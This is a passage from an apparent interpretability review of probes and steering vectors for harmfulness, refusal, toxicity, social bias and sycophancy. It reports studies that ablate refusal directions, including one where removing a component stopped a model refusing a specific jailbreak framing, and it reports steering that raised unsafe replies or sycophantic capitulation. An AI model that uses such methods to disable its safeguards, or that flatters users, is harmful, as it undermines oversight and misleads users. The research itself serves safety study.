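The 5% of energy that an effective rank of 1 leaves out may still matter. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure to how safety training changes activations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse disguised harmful requests, then fitted a matrix W that maps each activation before training to the corresponding one after it. The singular values of W − I, where I is the identity matrix, show how many directions the training altered. With ordinary supervised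 training, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 by the last layer.

The largest component responded to harmful subjects and predicted refusal. Smaller ones responded to the framing of the request, such as the words "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", or a mention of ChatGPT. The sixth component at layer 14 responded to prompts that combined an imaginary scene with a demand to begin "Sure, I'm happy to help". When Pan and colleagues removed it, the model could no longer refuse this kind of attack but still refused others. The smaller components track ways of disguising a request, not types of harm, so they don't support the idea of 55 separate concepts. However, they show that a component can be essential for refusing one kind of prompt even if it accounts for little of the total energy.

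Directions for different types of harm were less alike in Olmo 3 7B, a model whose developers have released versions from throughout its training. Researchers tracked directions for seven types through 39 of these versions, using 1,000 harmful prompts per type and harmless prompts from Alpaca for all seven. Directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs stayed close to one another, while privacy violation stayed well apart. Hate speech and discrimination fell in between, so a shared source of harmless prompts does not always make harm directions nearly identical. These directions may have differed more than the 55 probes did because of the larger samples, the difference-of-means method or the different model.

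However, much of this grouping was already visible before the model was trained. Random weights encode nothing about privacy or violence, so the early grouping must come from the words and form of the prompts. The grouping changed most in early pretraining and was fairly stable afterwards. When the developers trained the model to follow instructions, the directions for privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the direction for general harm but did not merge with it. The directions for types of harm differ, but an unknown part of the difference comes from vocabulary.

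*HarmThoughts* (2026) also reports distinct directions for different kinds of harmful behaviour in the written reasoning of four models. It compared only four selected pairs of behaviours, which is too few to show how harmful behaviour divides up in general.

### Toxicity of the input and the output

A toxicity probe can measure toxicity in the text that a model reads or in the text that it is about to write. These are different constructs, but a model that continues an abusive comment will often write something abusive too, so a probe for output toxicity could do well by detecting toxicity in the input.

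Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Probing*, studied more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models and found that activations contained a good deal of information about the toxicity of both the input and the text that followed, particularly in the lower layers. By contrast, Mishra and colleagues found that the link between activations and the model's own refusal behaviour appeared in the middle layers and grew stronger towards the end. Toxicity may depend largely on the words themselves, which could explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and measures.

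Waldis and colleagues also found that models which encoded the toxicity of the input more strongly produced *less* toxic text, and they report both correlational and causal evidence for this. One possible reason is that a model has to detect abuse to avoid continuing it. The finding compares different models, so toxic inputs could still lead to more toxic outputs within each one. An accurate toxicity probe is therefore no sign that the model is prone to producing abuse.

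Pretraining data affects how well a model encodes toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compared two models of about one billion parameters. One was trained only on a standard web dataset, and the other was trained on the same dataset plus text from the forum 4chan, which made up 25% of the total. Toxicity probes were more accurate on average for the second model, so toxicity can become easier to detect from activations without any refusal training.

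Toxicity may not be a single direction either. Waldis and colleagues found that behaviour and internal encoding varied between attributes such as threats. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained a toxicity probe on 561,808 online comments and used it to find related vectors in the model's weights. Two of the main components of those vectors corresponded mostly to sexual words such as "nude", which need not be rude or disrespectful. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) places toxicity in a subspace with 0.12% to 0.47% of the dimensions in the models it tested. In a model with 4,096 activation entries, that would be about 5 to 19 directions.

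### Toxicity compared with harmfulness and refusal

Few studies directly compare toxicity probes with harmfulness or refusal probes. The closest to a direct comparison is a failed experiment in an appendix to *From Directions to Cones* (2025). The researchers took the difference between mean activations on toxic and benign statements about minority groups as a candidate toxicity direction, then ablated it. The model stopped giving outright refusals such as "I cannot respond" but still would not write toxic text. This hints that the direction overlapped with refusal, or at least with its stock phrases. But the researchers concluded that they had not found a valid toxicity direction, so the result is weak evidence about how toxicity and refusal are related.

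There is better evidence that toxic wording affects refusal itself. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined models asked to rewrite hate speech without the hate, which is a harmless task. On one dataset, the texts that each model wrongly refused to rewrite were more toxic on average than the whole dataset, except for Mistral, where the averages were almost equal. The pattern was similar on two other datasets, with a few exceptions. Toxicity and refusal scores could therefore correlate in ordinary use even if the model represents the two concepts separately.

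The same task would make a good test for probes, because the request is harmless, the text is toxic, and the model sometimes refuses. A toxicity probe should score high, a harmfulness probe should score low, and a refusal probe should score high only when the model refuses. Politely worded requests for help with a crime would test the opposite case, where toxicity should score low and harmfulness high.

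## Do probes for different social biases measure different biases?

Because social bias is a pattern across groups, it is the hardest of the four concepts to read from a single activation. Suppose a model scores job applicants out of 10, and write y(x, g) for the score it gives CV x when the applicant belongs to group g. The bias is an average difference:

bias = average over CVs of [y(x, A) − y(x, B)]

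If a model gives a woman's CV a 7, whether that score is biased depends on what the model would have given the same CV with a man's name. The activation for the woman's CV may not contain that information. A "bias" probe reads one activation at a time, so in practice it detects something that tends to accompany bias.

### Three things a bias probe may detect

A bias probe may detect that the text mentions a particular group. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained linear probes on pairs of sentences that differed only in a word or phrase such as "man" or "woman". They covered gender, race, religion and age in six models, four of them versions of GPT-2. The AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and category. But the labels were the groups, so the gender probe only distinguished men from women. A perfectly fair model would also need that information,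 for example to choose between "he" and "she" later in the text.

When only 30% of the sentences named a group and the rest had random labels, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The random labels alone account for most of this drop. In 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of sentence pairs, neither sentence names a group, so the probe ranks them no better than chance. Even if it ranked every other pair correctly, its AUROC would be 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755.

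A probe may instead detect that the text states a stereotype. StereoSet, a dataset often used for such probes, follows "My friend is from Norway" with either "It's so cold there" or "They have so many beaches". In *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, Lu and Rimsky (2024) computed directions for gender, race and religious bias from stereotyped and anti-stereotyped examples, using StereoSet and some prompts of their own. Such a direction might also give a high score to an essay that quotes a stereotype to refute it.

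Finally, a probe may detect that the model is about to act on a stereotype. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) trained small neural networks to predict, from activations during a model's written reasoning, whether it would choose the stereotyped answer, the opposite answer or "unknown", and judged them by how often they matched the model's choice. This is the closest of the three to behaviour, but a single stereotyped answer could be a guess. Stereotyped answers indicate bias only if the model chooses them more often than the opposite ones over many questions.

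All three could be called "gender bias probes", which would be an example of the jingle fallacy.

### Do measures of the same bias agree?

If two measures of gender bias do not agree, their low correlation with a measure of racial bias is not evidence that the two biases differ. Researchers therefore first have to show that measures of the same bias agree (convergent validity), which they have had trouble doing for years.

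Early studies measured bias in word embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether words about careers lie closer to male names than to female ones. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2020) found that WEAT scores did not reliably correlate with differences in how well finished applications worked for different groups. It advised developers to test each application directly instead of relying on such internal measures. For *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle and colleagues (2021) trained five language models to classify biographies by occupation. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in the classifications, while the stereotype benchmark CrowS-Pairs correlated less.

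Some of the disagreement between internal and behavioural measures came from differences in the test materials. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with biased behaviour when both were tested on the same dataset. When the internal measure used a different dataset, the correlation nearly disappeared (r² = 0.025). *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) gave WEAT the same words as the behavioural tests. The correlations became moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but stayed low for detecting hate speech.

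Recent models show a similar gap between what they associate with a group and how they treat it. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. When the models divided 100 points among levels of status, such as more or less prestigious universities, Gemini 3.6 Flash put 62 more points on high status for elite surnames than for common ones. The models then scored otherwise identical profiles for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. Gemini's scores for elite and common surnames differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no model consistently favoured the elite names.

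Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the difference in treatment was only 0.20. This is weak evidence, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8 and there was little difference in treatment to predict. The contrast within Gemini is better evidence that a model can have an association without acting on it. However, the study does not test probes, because both measures came from the models' answers.

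Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, computed an "expertise" direction by subtracting the average activation for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from the average for sentences by self-described experts. Steering along this direction made Llama and Gemma models write more complex answers. The researchers then added remarks such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income" to career questions and measured how far each remark moved the expertise score.

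Socioeconomic status affected both the expertise score and the reading level of the answers. Race and gender affected the score but had little effect on reading level, which Fuentes and Mueller interpret as hidden bias. However, they also report, below their main results, that they saw no significant differences by gender or race. Some of the shifts are also hard to match to familiar stereotypes, since Gemma-2-9B gave high expertise scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. The added words could be affecting the score in some way unrelated to competence. Rewording the remarks without changing the group would test this.

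Their hiring experiment is another reason not to treat the score as a measure of the model's judgement. Subtracting the expertise direction cut Llama's hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%, so the direction affects decisions. But without steering, the candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

Behavioural tests can also disagree with each other. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding realistic details, such as a company's culture or a demand to be selective, brought out race and gender biases of up to 12% in models that had seemed fair in simpler hiring tests. A probe could therefore fail to predict one test and still predict another. Desai and colleagues found that gender and racial bias measured on the same benchmark can agree more closely than gender bias measured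 on two different benchmarks.

### How much do the biases overlap?

In hiring decisions, at least, models can favor some disadvantaged groups and disfavor others. Across the instruction-tuned models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely than White ones, but disabled candidates were 6% less likely than others. A single score for bias against disadvantaged groups could not describe all three differences.

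Evidence from inside the model suggests more overlap. Lu and Rimsky found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the gender and race directions in Llama 2 7B Chat. All three pairs of bias directions had higher cosine similarities there than in the base model, which has no chat training. Lu and Rimsky also had the chat model complete sentences about people's jobs while steering it with the race direction and subtracting a refusal direction. It made the woman a teacher and the man a software engineer, and described a Muslim man as a terrorist. When steered with the gender direction instead, it made both the woman and the man doctors. These are single replies, but they give little reason to think the gender direction measured gender bias better than the race direction did.

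In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) looked at individual neurons instead of directions. They turned stereotyped sentences into fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "___ are always too sensitive about things". For each of seven biases, they picked the 500 neurons that most increased the probability of the stereotyped word ("Women") relative to the alternative ("Men"). Any two biases shared between 11.4% and 80.8% of their neurons, depending on the pair and the model. Two random sets of 500 would share almost none, since these models have hundreds of thousands of neurons. In Llama, disability overlapped least with the other biases, sharing an average of 14% of its neurons with each.

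Switching these neurons off reduced bias on the question-answering benchmark BBQ, by as much as 85% in Llama. But the bias score was

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

where the share leaves out "unknown" answers. A model that picks one of the two people at random has a share of 0.5 and a score of 0, so damage to the model can look like fairness. Llama's average on general benchmarks fell from 53% to 43%, which makes its result hard to interpret. The result for Olmo is more convincing, as bias fell by 26% and general performance by only 1.5 percentage points.

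Reducing one social bias can reduce another or make it worse. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), strengthening neurons found using questions about racial bias also reduced gender bias. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one bias often made another worse, and that religious bias was especially closely linked to the others.

How researchers choose what to remove can even reverse the result. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked Gemma-2-9B to assign a gender, race or level of education to each of 41 professions. They measured bias as the distance of its answers from an even split for gender and race, and from US employment statistics for education. They then removed sparse-autoencoder features, choosing either those that correlated with particular categories or those that most affected the model's answers (attribution).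 The table shows how bias changed when they removed features linked to education.

| How they chose the features | Education bias | Gender bias | Race bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −31% | −4% | +3% |
| Attribution | +75.5% | −9.7% | −9.4% |

Education and race bias appear almost independent in the first row, but appear to trade off against each other in the second. Only the selection of features changed between the rows, so neither pattern can be a fixed property of the two biases.

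### What do the bias directions share?

An overlap could come from a general signal for stereotypes, from the groups mentioned, or from the format of the questions.

When both texts in a pair name a group, the mere mention of a group is the least likely explanation, because subtraction cancels it. But subtraction doesn't cancel differences between the groups named. If most of the stereotyped texts concern women, minorities or disabled people, the directions could share a contrast between disadvantaged and dominant groups. Still, recognising a group and stereotyping it seem to be partly separable. When Shan and Mueller removed features that Gemma had used to guess race from names, racial bias about professions fell by 34%, but accuracy on the names fell by only 2%. Removing a different set of race features lowered accuracy on the names by 14.5%, with little effect on bias.

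It is harder to rule out that the probes partly measure a shared question format. Lu and Rimsky used multiple-choice questions with two options for every bias, and Gamboa and colleagues used the same fill-in-the-blank instruction. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed eight bias directions in Mistral 7B from pairs of BBQ questions that differed only in the answer letter. Steering with these directions raised accuracy on BBQ by an average of 12.8%. In one example, the model stopped blaming a driver named David Li and chose "Can't answer". All eight directions might partly encode a preference for that option. Steering age questions with the race direction could test this, but the researchers leave such tests to future work.

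Two bias directions can also look different because they were derived from text in different formats. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) derived its gender direction from third-person descriptions and its race direction from first-person sentences in two dialects. A low cosine between them could reflect grammar and dialect as much as any difference between gender and race.

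Lu and Rimsky gave the base and chat models the same questions, so the format alone does not easily explain why the bias directions were more alike in the chat model. They suggest that safety training led the model to group the biases together as topics to refuse. All three bias directions did have negative cosines with the refusal direction, but adding a bias direction still made the model refuse, perhaps because later layers detected the biased content.

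It is possible to calculate how much of the similarity refusal could explain. If two bias directions have a cosine of c with each other, and cosines of a and b with refusal, removing the refusal component leaves a cosine of

(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With c = 0.8 and a = b = −0.5, the result is 0.55/0.75 = 0.73, so refusal would account for little of the 0.8. To account for all of it, the refusal direction would need a cosine of about −0.89 with both directions.

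Steering with a direction for one bias can change another bias even if the two share no stereotype signal, because steering can disturb a model in many ways. In *CogBias* (2026), directions for four families of bias, such as errors of judgement, had similar effects on every family. General disturbance could explain this as well as a shared bias could. In *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026), directions computed without any race questions changed answers to questions about race, but also to questions that mentioned no race.

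A better test would compare gender and race directions, each built in two formats, such as multiple-choice questions and hiring decisions, with matched controls for every direction. The gender directions would pass Campbell and Fiske's same-method comparison if they were more similar to each other than either was to the race direction in its own format. None of these studies includes this test, so we can't tell from their cosines and overlaps how many separate biases a model represents.

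### Toxic statements as a measure of bias

The choice of dataset can also make it harder to distinguish bias from toxicity. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the side effects of steering, measures "explicit bias" by asking whether the model agrees with toxic statements about social groups from the ToxiGen dataset. It uses BBQ to measure "implicit bias" and steers the two separately.

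Agreeing with an abusive claim about a group is a reasonable sign of prejudice, but a direction computed from this task could represent toxic language, the mention of a group, or agreement. *From Directions to Cones* used similar statements to look for a *toxicity* direction. If two developers trained probes on ToxiGen and called one "toxicity" and the other "bias", a high correlation between the scores would not be evidence of how the two concepts are related in the model.

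The words "explicit" and "implicit" cause further confusion. Fuentes and Mueller call a bias explicit if it shows in a model's behaviour on natural tasks, and implicit if the model encodes it without expressing it there. BBQ scores a model's answers, so any bias it detects has already affected behaviour. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports that explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose as models and their training data grew, but this trend may not apply to ToxiGen and BBQ, even though the labels match.

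To separate bias from toxicity, a developer would need examples that contain only one of them, such as polite stereotypes about women and insults that mention no group. A bias probe should score the stereotypes high and the insults low, and a toxicity probe should do the opposite. That result would show only that the bias probe detects stereotypes in text. To test whether it measures bias in the model, the developer would also have to check whether its scores predict how differently the model treats two people who differ only in their group.

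## What does it show when steering one behaviour changes another?

Harmfulness and refusal scores may rise together over a set of prompts just because the model refuses most harmful requests. A steering experiment removes this problem by keeping the prompts the same and changing only the activations, so a systematic change in the replies must come from the added vector.

The result is still evidence about the vector, not the concept it is named after. If adding a "toxicity" direction makes a model refuse more often, there are at least five possible reasons.

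| Explanation | How it would work here | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One shared concept | The model has a single representation behind both names | Steering with either direction changes both behaviours, and in the same relation |
| A causal chain | The model detects toxicity, and later layers turn this into refusal | Steering refusal does not change how toxic the model takes the text to be |
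| A mixed direction | The toxic training examples were also ones the model refused | The effect shrinks when the direction comes from matched controls |
| A change of style or length | The vector makes replies shorter, and short replies look like refusals | Many unrelated behaviours change too |
| Damage to the model | The vector pushes activations outside their normal range | Fluency or reasoning suffers, often whichever way the experimenter steers |

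Several of these explanations can be true at once. The reply inversion task was useful because it separated two directions that both increased refusal under ordinary steering. Most studies of side effects record only which behaviours change, which leaves several explanations open.

### Side effects on safety benchmarks

SteeringSafety, the benchmark by Siu and colleagues, covers nine areas of behaviour with 18 datasets. The researchers used five steering methods on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered five of the areas (refusal, two kinds of bias and two kinds of hallucination) and measured what happened in all nine. If y is the score on a dataset before steering and y′ the score after it, their two measures are

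effectiveness = average over the target's datasets of (y′ − y)/(1 − y)

entanglement = √(average over all other datasets of (y′ − y)²)

If steering raises the target score from 0.6 to 0.8, it achieves half of the possible improvement, so its effectiveness is 0.5. If one of four other scores rises by 0.1, another falls by 0.1 and two stay the same, the entanglement is √(0.02/4), or about 0.07. Entanglement would be the same if both scores had fallen by 0.1. It therefore measures the size of the side effects but not their direction, and it cannot distinguish between the explanations in the table.

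Average entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%, so general damage to the model is not the main explanation for changes in other behaviours. Entanglement was this low partly because the researchers discarded any setting that changed the model's output on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination.

Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation, were the most vulnerable, with declines of up to 76%. Suppressing refusal lowered accuracy on moral questions by up to 26%, but the effects on morality and explicit bias ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political opinions to the left and Llama's to the right. These cross-effects probably reflect the particular models and vectors, since the meaning of "hallucination"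 or "left-wing" is unlikely to produce opposite effects in two models.

A comparison of two steering methods in Llama supports this view. Both steered the model away from unsupported claims. The first used the difference in mean activations between answers to multiple-choice questions, and the second used the direction along which activations varied most. The second also reduced the other kind of hallucination, in which the model contradicts a text it has just read, but the first made it worse. The model and target were the same, so the cross-effect depended on how the researchers built and applied the vector.

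When Siu and colleagues steered Qwen only on prompts that resembled the target data, improving its implicit bias score could worsen its explicit bias score. This would be hard to explain if Qwen had a single representation of social bias. But the implicit test includes an "unknown" option, while in the explicit test the model has to say whether it agrees with a toxic statement, so a vector that changed how the model handles answer options could also raise one score and lower the other. The gains were also small, with no bias intervention achieving 20% of the possible improvement.

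Siu and colleagues suggest that steering has side effects because models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the directions for unrelated concepts overlap. They present this as a hypothesis that their data do not test.

### A matrix of cross-effects

Nine areas are too few to show whether cross-effects follow a pattern. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours range from empathy and the use of analogies to strictness of refusal. For each one, they computed a difference-of-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept only the directions that changed the target behaviour as intended, which left 47 to 52 per model.

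Each cell of their cross-effect matrix gives the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j. To fill it, they steered the model at five strengths and generated four replies at each strength for each of 96 prompts. A language-model judge then scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores:

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

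Here α is the steering strength, ᾱ is its average and s is the score for behaviour j. The cell is the average slope over the 96 prompts. For example, if the score rises steadily from 1.8 to 2.2 as the strength goes from −2 to 2, the slope is 0.1. Multiplying the slope by the width of the range, 4, gives the total change, 0.4 points.

In 33% to 50% of the pairs, steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. General disturbance explains little of these effects, because random directions in a small control changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, and the researchers had used only strengths at which the text stayed coherent. In the smallest model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

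The signs of the effects can rule out a single shared concept. If two behaviours both reflected one concept, steering A would change B in the same direction as steering B changes A, because either both would rise with the concept or one would rise as the other fell. But the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant. Almost all of these opposite signs reappeared when the researchers split the prompts into random halves. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer has room for caveats, while a model that concentrates on caveats gives less detail.

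The scores depend on the language model used as the judge. A second model from another family agreed closely with it, but a partly blind check by one of the researchers met the researchers' own standard for only 4 of 15 behaviours, including detection of harmful intent.

### One pattern under steering, many in ordinary text

In all three models, a single pattern explains about 64% of the variance across the matrix's thousands of cells. The pattern ranges from short, punchy answers to ones where the model takes more initiative, gives more examples and builds up its explanations step by step. One interpretation is that many of the 67 names refer to the same construct, such as elaboration.

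Ong and colleagues tested this by having the judge score unsteered replies from the same models. The largest pattern then explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance. If the behaviours were one construct, their scores should rise and fall together without steering too, but they mostly did not. The low figure also shows that the judge was not simply giving every behaviour the same score.

Two behaviours can look separate in ordinary text and nearly identical under steering. Suppose their scores are a + e and b + e, where e is how much the model elaborates, and a, b and e vary independently. In ordinary text, a and b each have a variance of 1 and e has a variance of 0.1, so the scores correlate at 0.1/1.1 = 0.09. If an experimenter then applies many different steering vectors that push elaboration up or down, the variance of e might rise to 4. The correlation becomes 4/5 = 0.8, although a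 and b are still independent. A high correlation under steering is therefore weak evidence for a single construct, because the vectors may only be changing the same general feature of the reply. The same caution applies to the similar effects that different refusal directions have on how often a model refuses.

The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 64% comes from raw changes in scores, which give more weight to behaviours that are easy to move. The researchers also calculated an effective number of patterns after putting the behaviours on a common scale:

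effective number = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + ...)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of variance that each pattern explains. This was 4.6 to 4.9 under steering and 28.9 to 31.9 in ordinary text. A value of 4.6 to 4.9 means that the largest pattern must explain between about 20% and 47% of the rescaled variance. That is less than 64%, but still at least double its share in ordinary text.

Reply length alone does not account for the dominant pattern of cross-effects. A model in which steering changed the length and the length changed the scores explained 11% to 19% of the variance in cross-effects, and the dominant pattern remained when Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length. However, 43% to 50% of the significant cross-effects lay mostly outside that pattern. For four core safety behaviours, the pattern accounted for about 42% of the total squared effects in the Gemma models and 60% in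 Qwen.

### Can a cosine predict side effects?

If the cosine between two directions predicted how steering one behaviour affects the other, researchers could do much less testing. They have often used similarity to the refusal direction to check whether steering another behaviour is safe, but two studies from 2026 disagree about whether this works.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and measured how this changed the rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests. In five of the models, the cosine between a steering direction and the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variance in that change under one kind of adversarial wording. Directions pointing away from refusal made unsafe replies more common. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the cosine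 explained only 2%.

Ong and colleagues found almost the opposite. Over all pairs of behaviours, the ordinary cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in cross-effects for behaviours left out of the fit, and the best variant explained 23%. The correlation between a direction's similarity to refusal and its measured effect on refusal was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. A useful check would need a clearly positive correlation. Any cosine is also symmetric, so it cannot predict cases where steering one behaviour increases another but steering the second decreases the first.

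The choice of model is not the reason for the disagreement, because both studies used Qwen2.5-7B. Their designs differ in several other ways.

| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steering directions per model | about 9 | 46 to 51 in the refusal check |
| Source of these directions | Answers to multiple-choice questions | Prompts that express or suppress a behaviour |
| Refusal direction | Harmful minus harmless instructions | Prompts that express refusal minus prompts that suppress it |
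| Outcome | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Judged strictness of refusal on six kinds of prompt |

The count of nine directions follows from the correlation and p-value that Li and colleagues report for the smallest model. Nine is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the conflict with Ong and colleagues' results. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 95% interval around Li and colleagues' correlation would run from about 0.66 to 0.98 in magnitude, while the interval in Ong and colleagues' study reaches only 0.19 with the expected sign.

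The outcomes probably matter more. Only one of Ong and colleagues' six sets of prompts contains borderline-harmful requests. The others ask for things like a fixed piece of code or a scene with an astronaut, which the model has little reason to refuse, so averaging over all six could hide an effect on refusal. Li and colleagues report a high correlation, but they describe their cosines as forming two clusters, one pointing towards refusal and one away from it. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the contrast between the clusters, and any other difference between the two groups of traits could produce it equally well.

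Li and colleagues also tested whether the overlap causes the change in unsafe replies by removing the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change by about 15% to 25%. The overlap therefore caused some of the effect, but most of the effect remained after the removal. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore the removed part.

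Measuring Li and colleagues' outcome for each of Ong and colleagues' 50 or so directions would help most to answer the question. For now, every steering vector is worth testing, even one with a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction, and a strong overlap is a good reason to test carefully.

### Why perpendicular directions can interact

Even if two directions are perpendicular in one layer, later layers can combine them, as in the earlier example of harmfulness and refusal. The interaction can also be nonlinear. For example, many models divide each activation by its overall size before passing it to a layer. An activation of (3, 0) would become (1, 0). If an experimenter adds 4 to the second entry, the activation is (3, 4), which has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The first entry the layer receives is now 40% smaller, although the experimenter changed only the second.

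For this reason, Wollschläger et al. propose a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Two directions are independent if intervening on either one does not affect the other, linearly or nonlinearly, through the later layers. They found several refusal directions that meet this criterion. Since several independent directions can control the same behaviour, independence does not show that two directions represent different concepts.

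Wollschläger et al. also used optimisation to find refusal directions, with a penalty for changing the model's replies to harmless requests. Ablating a difference-of-means refusal direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The drop was about 40% smaller on average with the optimised directions. This difference came from the choice of direction, so removing refusal does not necessarily lower TruthfulQA scores as much as the difference-of-means result suggests.

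Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran a cleaner test with concepts that nobody would confuse. They generated sentences with known labels for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area, and used sparse autoencoders to find features for these concepts in two small models. By the usual correlational measures, most features responded to only one concept. The researchers then steered the feature that best matched each label, such as "past tense", and used probes on the final layer to measure the effects. They defined

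selectivity = size of the effect on the target / sum of the sizes of the effects on labels of other concepts

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the training data. Each label was compared with seven to nine labels from other concepts, so the target moved roughly two to seven times as much as a typical unrelated label. Steering a feature for tense could therefore also change sentiment, even though the two concepts are clearly different and their features had looked separate.

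When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result almost exactly equalled the sum of their separate effects. Effects can add up this way even when each feature changes more than one concept. For example, if one feature raises past tense by 2 and positive sentiment by 1, and another does the reverse, steering both raises each concept by 3. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure several outcomes after an intervention, because neither separate features nor additive effects are enough to show independent control.

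### Detecting a behaviour and steering it

A probe can measure its concept perfectly and still make a poor steering vector. Suppose the first entry of an activation is harmfulness plus text length, and the second is text length. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the length and recovers harmfulness exactly. But adding (1, −1) to the activation also lowers the second entry, so the activation then represents a shorter text. If harmful and harmless examples have the same average length, the difference of means is (1, 0), and adding it changes only harmfulness. If (1, 0) were used as a probe, however, its score would be harmfulness plus length. So if steering with a probe's weights changes another behaviour, that does not prove that the probe's scores depend on the other concept.

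Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared probing with steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations. They measured steering mainly by asking the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour. A value of 1 means that steering shifted the model's answer by as much as its answers normally differ between transcripts without the behaviour and transcripts with it.

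On real high-stakes conversations, logistic regression was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.737 for a difference of means. But at the highest steering strength, the difference of means moved the model's judgement by 1.34, compared with 0.32 for logistic regression. The same pattern held for deception but reversed for sycophancy, where a difference of means at the last token detected best and a probe that had learned which tokens to weight steered best. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with last-token directions, so the reversal may come from the choice of tokens. They also chose the steering layers using differences of means, which favours that method.

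The best layers for detection and steering also differed. High-stakes situations were easiest to detect at layer 20 and sycophancy at layer 19, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. A researcher who steers at the layer where a probe detects best could find no effect and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

Changing the model's judgement of a text did not necessarily change how it behaved. The vector that shifted its judgement of high-stakes conversations by 1.34 raised the rating of its own replies only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. For sycophancy on maths questions, adding the difference-of-means vector at a lower strength raised the rating of its replies from about 1 to 9.42 but moved its judgement 0.92 in the opposite direction. Those replies were also much less coherent, so damage from steering may explain some of the disagreement. Whether a study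 finds a cross-effect can therefore depend on whether it measures judgements or replies.

A direction that accurately predicts a behaviour does not necessarily influence it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer because the user objects. In Qwen2.5-7B, such a direction had an AUROC of 0.778, and ablating it reduced these reversals by 4.8 percentage points. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a direction with an AUROC of 0.710 passed the same validation test, but ablating it had no detectable effect.

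### Separating kinds of sycophancy

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete attempt to separate related behaviours. It divides sycophancy into agreement with a user's false claim and exaggerated praise of the user, and compares both with genuine agreement, where the claim is true. The researchers used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model could answer correctly. They varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently, to break the correlations that would otherwise mix the directions for the three behaviours.

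They then steered each behaviour with a difference-of-means vector and measured how much all three behaviours changed. The table shows the average change across all layers, in percentage points.

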